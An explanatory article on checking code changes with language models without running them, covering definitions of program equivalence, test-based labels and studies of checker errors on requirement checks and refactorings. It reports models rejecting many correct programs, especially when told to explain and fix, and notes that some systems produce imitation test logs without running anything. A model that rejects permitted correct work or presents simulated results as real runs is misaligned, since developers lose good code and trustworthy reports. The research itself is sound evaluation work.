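# Checking code changes with language models without running the code, and where such checks fail

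## What is being checked, and against what

An execution-free check is a judgement of a program's correctness made by reading its source code, without running the program or its tests. Human reviewers have long done this, and large language models now can too. A developer gives the model some code and a question about it, and the model returns a verdict, usually yes or no. The checker is the model together with its prompt and any tools it can use.

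Take a small example. A school website uses this Python function:

```python
def average(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Its specification, the statement of what it should do, is one sentence: return the mean of the scores, or 0 if there are none. The function doesn't do that yet. Given an empty list it divides by zero, and Python raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless other code catches it. A developer proposes a fix:

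```diff
 def average(scores):
-    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
+    return sum(scores) / max(len(scores), 1)
```

A set of edits in this form is called a patch, or diff. A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added line. The new line never divides by less than 1, so an empty list gives 0 / 1, which Python evaluates to 0.0.

Whether the checker should accept this patch depends on whether the standard is the written requirement, the function's old behaviour, or another fix the maintainers trust.

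### One patch, three answers

The patch passes when checked against the written requirement, because it returns the mean for any non-empty list and 0.0 is equal to 0. Jin and Chen (2026) studied this kind of check in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models an English description and a Python function and asked whether the code met the requirement.

The patch fails when checked against the old behaviour, because an empty list used to raise an exception and now produces a number. The developer wanted this change, but another page of the site may depend on the exception, for instance by catching it and displaying "no scores yet". After the patch, that page would show 0.0. Comparison with the old behaviour is the natural check for a refactoring, which restructures code and should leave its behaviour unchanged. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes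 in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, ran such checks on refactorings that an automatic tool had made to a Python library. In their prompt, behaviour includes outputs, exceptions, externally visible state and timing.

The third standard is a reference patch, a fix already known to be correct. Suppose the maintainers had written this one:

```python
def average(scores):
    if not scores:
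        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The two fixes return equal values for every list of numbers, but they differ in two cases. On an empty list, the reference returns the integer 0 and the developer's version returns 0.0, which looks different on a web page. If a caller passes `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, the reference returns 0 while the developer's version raises an exception. Whether the patch matches the reference therefore depends on which inputs are legitimate and which differences count.

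Conversely, if a developer only stores `sum(scores)` in a variable before dividing, the change preserves the function's old behaviour, but the function still violates its specification.

Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, make the hidden choices explicit. Before any comparison they fix a set $D$ of admissible inputs and a rule $O$ for which results a caller can observe and how to compare them. They also fix assumptions about the outside world (files, libraries, clocks) and a policy for programs that run too long. Under those conventions, programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent when

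$$\forall x \in D:\quad O(P(x)) = O(Q(x)).$$

The two fixes to `average` are equivalent if $D$ contains only lists of numbers and $O$ compares numbers by value, but they stop being equivalent if $D$ also includes `None` or if $O$ compares printed text.

Definitions of equivalence can reasonably differ. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing models on equivalence, varies its definition by the kind of program. For graphics-processor code, it ignores floating-point rounding errors. For assembly code, it compares only the specified output registers. For solutions to programming contests, it considers only the inputs that the problem description allows. Each prompt includes the relevant definition. Without it, a checker has to assume one, and two checkers can then disagree about a patch that both have read correctly.

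Comparison with a reference also can't show whether behaviour added by a patch is wanted. If a candidate handles `None` and the reference crashes on it, the comparison reveals only the difference. Kachroo and colleagues label such a patch an "extension" candidate and leave its merit to be judged by a human or against the issue description or the tests. Comparison with old behaviour has the same limit, and it also treats any existing bug as correct.

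### Why no procedure settles every case

Two programs are strictly equivalent if they have the same observable behaviour on every valid input. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program.

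For equivalence the argument is short. Take any program `P` and any input `i`, and write a new function:

```python
def average_2(scores):
    P(i)                    # discard any output or error
    return average(scores)
```

If `P` stops on input `i`, `average_2` returns whatever `average` returns, so the two are equivalent (ignoring running time). If `P` runs forever, `average_2` never returns, so the two are not equivalent. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program stops. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

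The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is right about every pair. A checker can still be right about `average` and many other functions, but any real one has to restrict the programs it accepts, make mistakes, or sometimes decline to answer. FEAGENT, a system built by Kachroo and colleagues, declines by returning "unclear" when the evidence conflicts or leaves relevant paths through the code uncovered.

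### Tests, and equivalence modulo tests

Most projects judge correctness by tests. A test is a short piece of code that calls the program with a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is a project's collection of tests. For a bug fix, the tests are of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, such as a test that `average([])` equals 0. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, already pass and should continue to pass, such as a test that `average([4, 8])` equals 6.

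Benchmark builders have to confirm that the tests belong in these groups. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a typical procedure. For most of its task types, the fail-to-pass tests must fail and the pass-to-pass tests must pass before the reference patch is applied, and both groups must pass afterwards. The builders run the relevant tests five times and discard tasks whose results vary.

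Identical test results are a workable substitute for strict equivalence. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a study of repository patches, Ugare and Chandra (2026) call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if the project's test suite gives identical pass and fail results for both. Anyone with a working test environment can determine this by running the suite, so researchers can use the result as ground truth, the label against which they score a checker's verdict, although tests are imperfect labels.

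Equivalence modulo tests ignores any behavior the tests don't cover. The two fixes to `average` pass both tests above, so they are equivalent modulo those tests, even though they treat `None` differently. Two patches that fail the same tests are also equivalent modulo tests, even if they are wrong in unrelated ways. When one of the pair is a reference patch that passes every test, equivalence means only that the candidate passes every test too. A checker scored this way is predicting test results, even if its prompt is worded in terms of equivalence.

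Kachroo and colleagues measured how often patches that pass the tests still behave differently from the reference patch. They took 331 passing patches that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests and reference patches. FEAGENT flagged 109 as behaving differently, and direct execution confirmed 94 of those, or 28.4% of the whole set. The true share could be higher, since they used direct execution to check only the flagged patches. Some of the differences may be ones that no user would object to, such as 0 instead of 0.0, so the figure should not be read as a bug rate.

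### Why anyone would skip running the code

The obvious reason to check a change without running the code is that there may be no tests to run. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17.17% of the open-source projects it examined, though the share was 67.2% among large projects. Those figures are old, but recent changes written by coding agents also often come without tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. Of the 4,387 agent-written pull requests that changed non-test code, 50.4% did not change any tests. Humans do not seem to do better. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found tests in 42.9% of pull requests with agent involvement and 40.0% of those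 without.

An existing test suite may also miss the change altogether. In 64.8% of the merged Python pull requests for which Dipongkor and colleagues could measure coverage, the project's existing tests did not execute any of the changed lines, so passing them was no evidence that the patch worked. Coverage was higher in Java projects, where existing tests executed 61.5% of changed lines, compared with 27.0% in Python.

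A project also needs the right language version, packages, system libraries and services before it will start. Dipongkor and colleagues could build and measure only 34 of the 55 Python repositories and 10 of the 14 Java repositories they selected. Missing requirements tend to surface one at a time. For example, installing a package may reveal that a compiler is missing, the compiler may need a system library, and the tests may then need a running database. Old projects are harder to set up because packages disappear and interfaces change. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents set up environments for 200 Python repositories. Their own system reached a build success rate of 81.0%, and the coding agent Claude Code reached 71.5%. They had favoured repositories that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps, so ordinary projects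 should be easier.

The third reason concerns people who train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt needs a score. If the score comes from tests, every repository needs its own container image, a packaged copy of the project's environment, usually made with Docker. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes storing, managing and distributing these images as a heavy burden, especially for academic groups. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that private and legacy codebases often lack a reproducible environment or a thorough test suite, so they can't be used for test-based training.

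In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system that uses containers, the agent's own work takes up most of the time in each attempt. Preparing the container and running the verification add relatively little on average, although a few cases are very slow. The labour of building and maintaining thousands of environments is therefore probably a better argument for skipping execution than the time spent running tests.

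Someone who has a single patch, a working environment and tests that reach the changed lines should run the tests, since none of this helps in that case. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) favour execution-free scoring for its low overhead, but concede in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* that it can be less reliable and that superficial features of a patch, such as its style, can sway it.

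### How much the checker gets to see

Execution-free checks vary widely in how much work the model does. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a minimal version, in which the model receives a problem description and a candidate solution and must answer only Yes or No, without reasoning first.

At the next level, the checker reads the patch once and may explain its answer. Oliveira and colleagues supplied only the diff and told the model to assume that all code outside it stayed the same. This takes little compute and works with any tool that can produce a diff. But a checker given only the diff of `average` cannot determine whether another file catches the old exception.

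A checker that can browse the repository can find out by searching for every call to `average` and reading the code around it. Zeng and colleagues have a model write a few questions about the patch, and other model instances then search the repository for answers with read-only commands. Raghavendra and colleagues have an agent study the repository and write a checklist before any patch is graded. A second model then grades each patch against the checklist without running the patch.

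Ugare and Chandra go slightly further and let the checker run small Python scripts, for example to see how a regular expression handles an unusual input. The scripts may not use the project's code, and the project's dependencies are not installed. For `average`, a one-line script would confirm that Python evaluates 0 / 1 to 0.0 rather than 0. Although these scripts run, the check still counts as execution-free because the patched program and its tests never do.

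Some systems imitate execution. Sun and colleagues trained one model to predict what a command would print and another to write a test report for a finished patch. Their output looks like a terminal log, down to the error messages, but the models predict it without running the code. Anyone who receives a report of passing tests from such a system should check whether the tests actually ran.

### Two ways to be wrong

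A checker can make two kinds of error. It can miss a fault or an unintended difference, which then reaches users, or it can raise a false alarm, which sends a developer looking for a problem that isn't there.

| | Code is correct, or behaves as before | Code is faulty, or behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | right | missed change |
| **Checker rejects** | false alarm | right |

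A single accuracy figure can hide a large gap between a model's accuracy on equivalent programs and on non-equivalent ones. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,500 pairs of short Python programs, half of them equivalent. One small model, GPT-4.1-nano, recognised 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones. Its overall accuracy was 55.49%, slightly above the 50% it would have scored by always answering "different". The weakness comes from the model rather than the task, since the strongest model tested, Qwen3-235B, got 99.69% of all pairs right. However, the programs were introductory exercises with at most five mechanical edits, which are much simpler than a patch to a large repository.

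Papers differ on which verdict they call "positive", so "false positive" and "recall" can mean different things from one paper to another. Jin and Chen use positive to mean that the code is correct, so a false positive is buggy code that the checker accepted. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses the term in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues use positive to mean that behaviour changed, so a false positive is a harmless refactoring that the checker flagged. They use recall for the share of real behaviour changes that the checker caught, while under Jin and Chen's labels it would be the share of correct programs that the checker accepted.

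## Checking code against a written requirement

A developer can check code against a written requirement by giving a language model both and asking whether the code meets the requirement. For the school website, the prompt would contain the one-sentence specification and the patched `average`. The developer may also ask the model to explain its answer and, if the answer is no, to correct the code.

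In the most detailed experiments so far, these extra requests mostly made the model reject more correct code.

### From text similarity to verdicts

Before language models could judge code, scoring a program without tests usually meant comparing its text with a reference solution. This method can score a faulty program above a correct one. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. A faulty program that never joins the sorted letters back into words scores 0.779 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences borrowed from machine translation. A correct program that uses loops where the reference has a single expression scores only 0.231.

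One method prompts a model twice. The model first identifies what the task requires, goes through the code's logic and reports any requirement the code fails to meet. It then uses that report to classify the code as correct or incorrect. The verdicts agreed with test results 80.56% of the time on average, and 73.13% of the time when the model was given no reference solution, which is the situation of a developer who has only a written requirement.

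The prompt has to contain the requirement itself, because a ticket number or a descriptive function name is a poor substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of 517 programming contest submissions was to pass. They measured the answers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one (0.5 is guessing). Replacing a bare problem identifier with the full problem statement raised ROC-AUC by 0.130 to 0.295 for the three models they could compare directly. The contest problems were new and the submissions private, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

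### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen measured both kinds of error by pairing a correct program with a buggy one for each of over 700 tasks, giving over 1,400 programs. They took the tasks from three public collections of small Python functions: HumanEval (164 introductory problems), MBPP (several hundred short exercises) and QuixBugs (40 algorithms with known defects). Typical bugs are a wrong operator, a wrong variable or a missing step.

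Five models checked every program with three prompts. With the plain prompt, the model must answer only "Yes" or "No". The second prompt also requires a short explanation after the answer. With the third, the model must first answer YES or NO, ignoring indentation errors and missing type hints. If the answer is NO, it must explain the failure by pointing to particular lines or behaviour, then fix the code.

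The table shows the percentage of buggy programs that each model accepted (missed changes) and of correct programs that it rejected (false alarms).

| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: buggy accepted | HumanEval: correct rejected | MBPP: buggy accepted | MBPP: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | plain | 2.4 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 35.9 |
| | + explanation | 0.0 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 74.1 |
| | + explanation and fix | 0.0 | 73.2 | near 0 | 87.9 |
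| Gemini 2.0 Flash | plain | 8.5 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 34.7 |
| | + explanation | 7.3 | 23.2 | 11.1 | 35.1 |
| | + explanation and fix | 5.5 | 34.1 | 7.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | plain | 2.4 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 58.5 |
| | + explanation | 1.2 | 34.1 | 6.9 | 55.7 |
| | + explanation and fix | 0.6 | 36.0 | 5.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | plain | 17.1 | 57.3 | 3.6 | 74.7 |
| | + explanation | 6.7 | 86.6 | 0.4 | 91.9 |
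| | + explanation and fix | 6.1 | 84.1 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | plain | 6.7 | 35.9 | 5.3 | 60.9 |
| | + explanation | 14.6 | 31.1 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| | + explanation and fix | 4.9 | 48.8 | 4.3 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o's results changed the most between prompts. With the plain prompt, it accepted 4 of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. When it also had to explain and fix, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 63.4%.

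In these results, the prompt with the fix produced more false alarms than the plain prompt for every model on every collection. It also let through fewer buggy programs on HumanEval and MBPP. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, barely changed Gemini, and made Mistral accept more of both the correct and the buggy code.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a filter that runs the proposed fix. In the second set, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 36.0% in the first, and Gemini rejected 25.0%, compared with 34.1%. Gemini's second results are below its plain-prompt results on all three collections, so the request for a fix may not affect it. The other four models show an increase over the plain prompt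 in both sets.

A model that rejects a lot of correct code can still miss many bugs. On QuixBugs, Mistral with the plain prompt rejected 40.0% of the correct programs and accepted 40.0% of the buggy ones. QuixBugs has only 40 pairs, so each program moves a rate by 2.5 percentage points, but the results differ greatly from those on HumanEval and MBPP.

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected every buggy HumanEval program but also 73.2% of the correct ones. A NO was therefore weak evidence of a bug, since it was only about 1.4 times as likely for buggy code as for correct code, compared with about 3.7 times with the plain prompt. A YES from the longest prompt was much stronger evidence, because no buggy program received one, but only about a quarter of the correct programs did. Half the programs in this experiment were buggy, and a different mix would change how often each verdict is right.

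### Why models reject correct code

When a model rejects a correct program, its explanation describes a fault that isn't there. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such explanations by their main complaint, and four kinds of complaint accounted for 87.2% of them. In the invented examples below, a model rejects the maintainers' correct version of `average`.

| Complaint | Share | What it might look like for `average` |
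|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The calculation is wrong and misses a step", with no input that gives a wrong result |
| Invented requirement | 14.1% | "The function must reject scores above 100" |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "A list with one score returns 0", when it returns that score |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | "It should return 0 if any score is missing", when the requirement says 0 if there are no scores |

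Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so telling the model to ignore style would probably not help much. The most common complaints were broad claims that the algorithm is wrong, often with no example to check. Jin and Chen suggest making the model cite the clause that the code violates and give an input and output that show the failure. A developer could then dismiss the complaint about single scores in seconds by working through `average([70])` by hand.

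Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short requirement can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one. A model that reasonably reads the requirement another way then counts as wrong. Test suites can also produce bad labels. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* started with 460 problems and had 374 left after removing those whose reference solution failed its own tests or whose tests an empty function could pass. Ambiguity and bad labels could explain some of the false alarms, but they can't explain why GPT-4o's false-alarm rate nearly tripled on the same HumanEval programs when only the prompt changed.

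Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Contradictions were uncommon, with 61 from GPT-4o and 147 from Gemini across thousands of answers. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model answered NO and then described the code as correct. In 88% of Gemini's, it answered YES and then described a fault, so a script that reads only the verdict would accept that code.

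Models can correctly reject buggy code but misdiagnose the bug. When they rejected buggy code, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, at least 91% of the time, but matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. The symptom match rate overstates the models' ability to diagnose bugs, because there are few symptoms to choose from and most bugs cause incorrect output. The bug-type match rate may understate it. In one example, a function that counts digits loops until the number equals 12, when it should loop until the number reaches 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave the correct one, but called the problem missing logic, whereas the label was a wrong value. The grader counted this as a mismatch, although a developer could have fixed the bug from the explanation.

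### Putting the analysis before the verdict

Asking for an explanation did harm here, whereas *CodeJudge* asked for an analysis and reported good results. One difference is that this explanation came after the verdict. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a later explanation can't inform the verdict unless the model also reasons privately beforehand. The second and third steps of the three-step prompt also apply only if the answer is NO, which may suggest to the model that a NO is expected.

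An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), gives some support to this reading. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs from the same three collections. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs with the plain prompt, 22.0% when it had to explain, and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix.

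They then tried two prompts that leave out the fix and put the verdict last. In the first, Two-Phase Reflective, the model lists everything the requirement obliges the code to do, including edge cases, and then marks each obligation as satisfied or not. In the second, Behavioral Comparison, the model summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point.

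For `average`, the first prompt should produce a list of two obligations: return the mean of the scores, and return 0 when there are none. A model can still invent a requirement, such as a maximum score of 100, but the list makes it easy to spot.

GPT-4o accepted 72.0% of the correct HumanEval programs with the first of these prompts and 85.4% with the second. The paper's baseline, labelled "Original", has the same figures as the plain prompt, so the comparison is with a bare yes-or-no question. Acceptance rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons (three models, three collections and two new prompts), stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest fall was for GPT-4o on MBPP, from 63.7% to 48.3% with the list of obligations.

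The two studies agree that asking for an explanation and a fix after the verdict usually increases false alarms. The 2025 study also found that analysis before the verdict often reduces them, but the 2026 study did not test the two new prompts. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study, while its MBPP rates were almost the same. The HumanEval rates may differ because the 2026 study took its programs from a different collection.

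A more serious limitation is that the 2025 study scored only correct code. A checker that always answered YES would have got a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the new prompts help a model tell correct code from buggy code or just make it more lenient. A team that wants to use them should first try them on a few dozen programs with known bugs.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 900 C++ programs written for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students. Human competitors and language models wrote the programs, a third of which were correct according to the official tests. Each model received the problem statement and one program, and had to judge whether the program was correct. For most rejections, it also had to give a diagnosis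 and a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. In the runs described here, the models had no tools, so they judged the programs by reading alone.

The next table gives error rates in percent. The acceptance rates for faulty programs follow from the precision and recall that Deng and colleagues report.

| Model | Easy: faulty accepted | Easy: correct not accepted | Hard: faulty accepted | Hard: correct not accepted |
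|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 49 | 13 | 75 |

On the easy problems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right about 94% of the time and showed no strong tendency to reject correct code. Contest problems at this level are at least as difficult as HumanEval's exercises, so frequently rejecting correct simple functions looks like a weakness of older or smaller models. However, contest statements are unusually precise and therefore harder to misread. Models may still misjudge code when the requirement is a vague ticket in a company's issue tracker.

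On the hard problems, both models again failed to accept correct programs far more often than they accepted faulty ones. Claude's figure may overstate how often it rejected correct programs. Its overall accuracy of 82.4% is lower than its precision and recall imply, so some of its runs probably ended without a usable verdict. Qwen, a much smaller open model, accepted only a quarter of the correct programs, and more than half of the programs it accepted were faulty.

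Deng and colleagues also ran the models on 1,046 faulty programs that had passed the standard tests of another contest site before a user found an input that broke them. GPT-5.5 rejected 89.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 75.7%. This set contains no correct programs, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. But GPT-5.5 also produced an input that broke the program in 77.0% of cases, and Claude did so in 67.1%. So a strong model can read self-contained programs with precise requirements and find many faults that an existing test suite misses. The estimated cost of the generated text was $0.29 per check for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude.

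No one appears to have repeated the comparison of prompts on models of this generation. The contest prompt asks for an explanation whenever the model rejects a program, but it usually also asks for a failing input, and Deng and colleagues did not compare it with a plain yes-or-no question. It is therefore unknown how much asking for an explanation or a fix would change current models' verdicts.

### A checker that accepted too much

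A related experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) produced the opposite kind of error. The experiment concerned formal specifications, which state in logical notation which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. A verifier, here Verus for the Rust language, can prove that a program satisfies the specification, but the proof is of little use if the specification doesn't match what the user wanted.

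One study had models translate contest problems into formal specifications and tested the results on concrete cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. It then had one of the models, GPT-5.3-Codex, judge its own specifications, given the problem in English and a few test cases. The model accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that failed the tests (25.7%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed (7.7%).

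One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that requires only that the two numbers are not both even. This condition is necessary, but it allows 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A checker can easily miss this kind of fault because everything in the specification is true of a correct answer, and the error is a missing requirement.

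Three differences from an ordinary requirement check could explain the leniency. The model was reviewing a specification, where a fault is often a missing condition. It had also been able to test its drafts on three valid examples while writing them, which would have removed many obvious errors before the review. And it was judging its own work, so a misunderstanding of the problem could have affected both the specification and the verdict. Agarwal and colleagues used only this model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

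## Comparing the program before and after a change

A developer who refactors a function rarely writes down what it should do, so the old version serves as the specification. The checker receives the code before and after the change and judges whether the two versions behave the same. This works even for undocumented code and suits any change that should preserve behaviour, such as a speed optimisation or a translation into another programming language.

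The developer first has to decide which effects count as behaviour and how much of the program to show the checker. Either choice can reverse the checker's verdict on an ordinary edit.

### Which effects count

Suppose a developer moves the addition in `average` into a helper function:

```diff
+def total(scores):
+    return sum(scores)
+
 def average(scores):
-    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
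+    return total(scores) / len(scores)
```

Every call to `average` gives the same result as before, but the file now also has a function called `total` that other files can import. If another file imports everything from this one and already has its own `total`, the import may overwrite it. Whether the edit changed the program's behaviour depends on whether that behaviour includes the names other files can import.

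Oliveira and colleagues define behaviour broadly for their Python refactorings. Their prompt lists outputs, exceptions, visible state and timing. They also instruct the model to treat added log messages, changed constants and a changed order of evaluation as possible changes in behaviour, and to ignore comments and whitespace.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for Java. It compares only the public methods that exist in both versions with the same name and parameters. Their return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state must match. Adding a helper like `total` doesn't count as a change under this rule. Deleting a public method doesn't count either, although any outside program that calls the method will stop working. The rule is reasonable for a self-contained application,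 but library maintainers would want a stricter one.

### How much the checker sees

A diff often leaves out the code that decides the answer. Here a developer renames the function:

```diff
-def average(scores):
+def mean(scores):
     return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The rename is harmless if every caller now uses the new name, but any caller that still uses the old name will crash. A checker given only this diff has to rely on an assumption about the callers or report that the result is uncertain.

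Oliveira and colleagues tell the model to assume that callers it can't see use the new name, unless the diff shows otherwise. In one experiment, Gheyi and colleagues let the model answer UNKNOWN instead. Showing the model the whole program removes this uncertainty, but a large project may not fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once.

### Python refactorings judged from the diff

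Oliveira and colleagues took their refactorings from Rope, an open-source refactoring tool for Python. Rope had applied them to TextBlob, a language-processing library of just over 3,000 lines. The researchers kept 217 refactorings that Rope had completed without reporting a problem, so Rope had missed any change in behaviour among them.

The checker was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough to run on a desktop computer. It judged each diff three times, and its most frequent answer counted. For ground truth, a Python developer with ten years of experience judged the same diffs by the same criteria.

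The expert found a change in behaviour in 64 of the 217 diffs. The model's recall was 0.91 and its precision 0.67, which means that it caught 91% of those changes and that 67% of the diffs it flagged were real changes. These rates correspond to roughly the following counts:

| | Expert: behaves as before | Expert: behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 124 | 6 |
| **Model flags a change** | 29 | 58 |

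The expert judged about 95% of the diffs that the model accepted to be safe, compared with 71% of all the diffs. A developer who read only the 87 flagged diffs, instead of all 217, would have found 58 of the 64 unsafe ones. The remaining third of the flagged diffs were false alarms.

These rates mostly describe one kind of refactoring, Inline Method, which accounted for 52 of the 64 changes. It replaces each call to a method with the method's body and then deletes the method. A team that mainly renames things or extracts helper methods could see quite different results.

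The 64 changes came from 13 distinct bugs in Rope. The researchers reported all 13, and Rope's developers accepted 12. The researchers counted a report as accepted if it kept its bug label and no maintainer rejected it, which is a fairly generous criterion. A maintainer reclassified the other report as an enhancement request because Rope doesn't support the operation.

One accepted bug involved TextBlob's `WordList` class, a list that converts each string added to it into a `Word` object. Its `extend` method adds several items at once by calling the class's own `append` method, which converts each string. Rope inlined `extend` and deleted it. The change could look harmless because calls to `extend` still worked, using a method of the same name that `WordList` inherits from Python's built-in list. But the inherited method adds plain strings, so later code that expects `Word` objects may fail.

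### A stronger model that flagged almost everything

Oliveira and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger commercial model. It flagged 197 of the 217 diffs, including all 64 that the expert considered changes. The expert had called the other 133 flagged diffs safe. Taken at face value, that is a false-alarm rate of 87%, compared with about 19% for the small model.

Much of the disagreement is over how much code to consider. Rope had also deleted a `WordList` method called `upper`. The diff contained no call to it, so the expert labelled the deletion safe. GPT-5.2 objected that any code calling `upper` would now raise an error. TextBlob is a published library, so the objection is correct for users who call `upper`. GPT-OSS-20B made the same objection, and both were scored as false alarms. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's 29 false alarms may therefore be defensible.

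The prompt supports both readings. Its instruction to use only the information in the diff favours the expert's reading. Its statement that code outside the diff is unchanged favours the other, because an unchanged program that calls `upper` will break.

Other objections are much less useful. When Rope extracted part of a method into a new method, GPT-5.2 pointed out that a subclass could define a method with the same name and so change the result. Python does allow this, but the diff contains no evidence of such a subclass. The same objection applies to almost any extracted method, so it does little to help a reviewer judge this one.

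Oliveira and colleagues attribute the 133 disagreements to scope, but they didn't check the disagreements against the whole project, so the number of real false alarms is unknown. The expert's labels are similarly weak because they rest on one person's reading of the diffs. Rope's developers confirmed most of the reported bugs, but nobody outside the study reviewed the diffs that the expert called safe.

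Even if most of its warnings were technically correct, GPT-5.2 would have saved a reviewer little work. It cleared only 20 diffs, and although the expert agreed with all of them, the reviewer would still have had to read the other 91%. A narrower definition of behaviour might help more than a different model. GPT-5.2 flagged the deletion of `upper` and the addition of a new public function, but neither would count as a change in behaviour under the rule that Gheyi and colleagues use.

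### Java refactoring bugs in complete programs

Gheyi and colleagues avoided the problem of missing context by using very small programs. They collected 226 bugs that users had reported in the refactoring tools of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, three widely used Java development environments. For each bug, they reconstructed a complete program as it was before and after the refactoring. The programs have 3 to 28 lines before the refactoring.

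In 185 cases the refactored Java program no longer compiles. In the other 41 it compiles but behaves differently. These labels are more reliable than an expert's opinion because the researchers compiled every program and, for each of the 41 behaviour changes, wrote a test that passes before the refactoring and fails after it.

A simplified version of one Eclipse bug looks like this:

```java
class A { int k() { return 10; } }
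class B extends A {
    int k() { return 20; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }   // calls A's k: 10
}
class C extends B { }
```

Eclipse moved `m` from `B` down to `C`. `super` refers to the parent class, which is `A` for code in `B` but `B` for code in `C`. `m` therefore now returns 20 instead of 10, although its text hasn't changed.

Each model received the complete program before and after the refactoring and had to classify the refactoring as correct, as causing a compilation error, or as changing behaviour. The table shows how many bugs each model classified correctly on its first run.

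| Model | Behaviour changes (of 41) | Compilation errors (of 185) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 | 185 | 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | 178 | 96.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 38 | 176 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 174 | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38 | 144 | 80.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 37 | 134 | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 57 | 27.9% |

Most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B comes from compilation errors. The compiler finds all 185 of these, so a developer who can compile the code doesn't need a language model for them. The two models did equally well on the behaviour changes, which the compiler can't find. But there were only 41 of those cases, so a score of 38 is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 97%.

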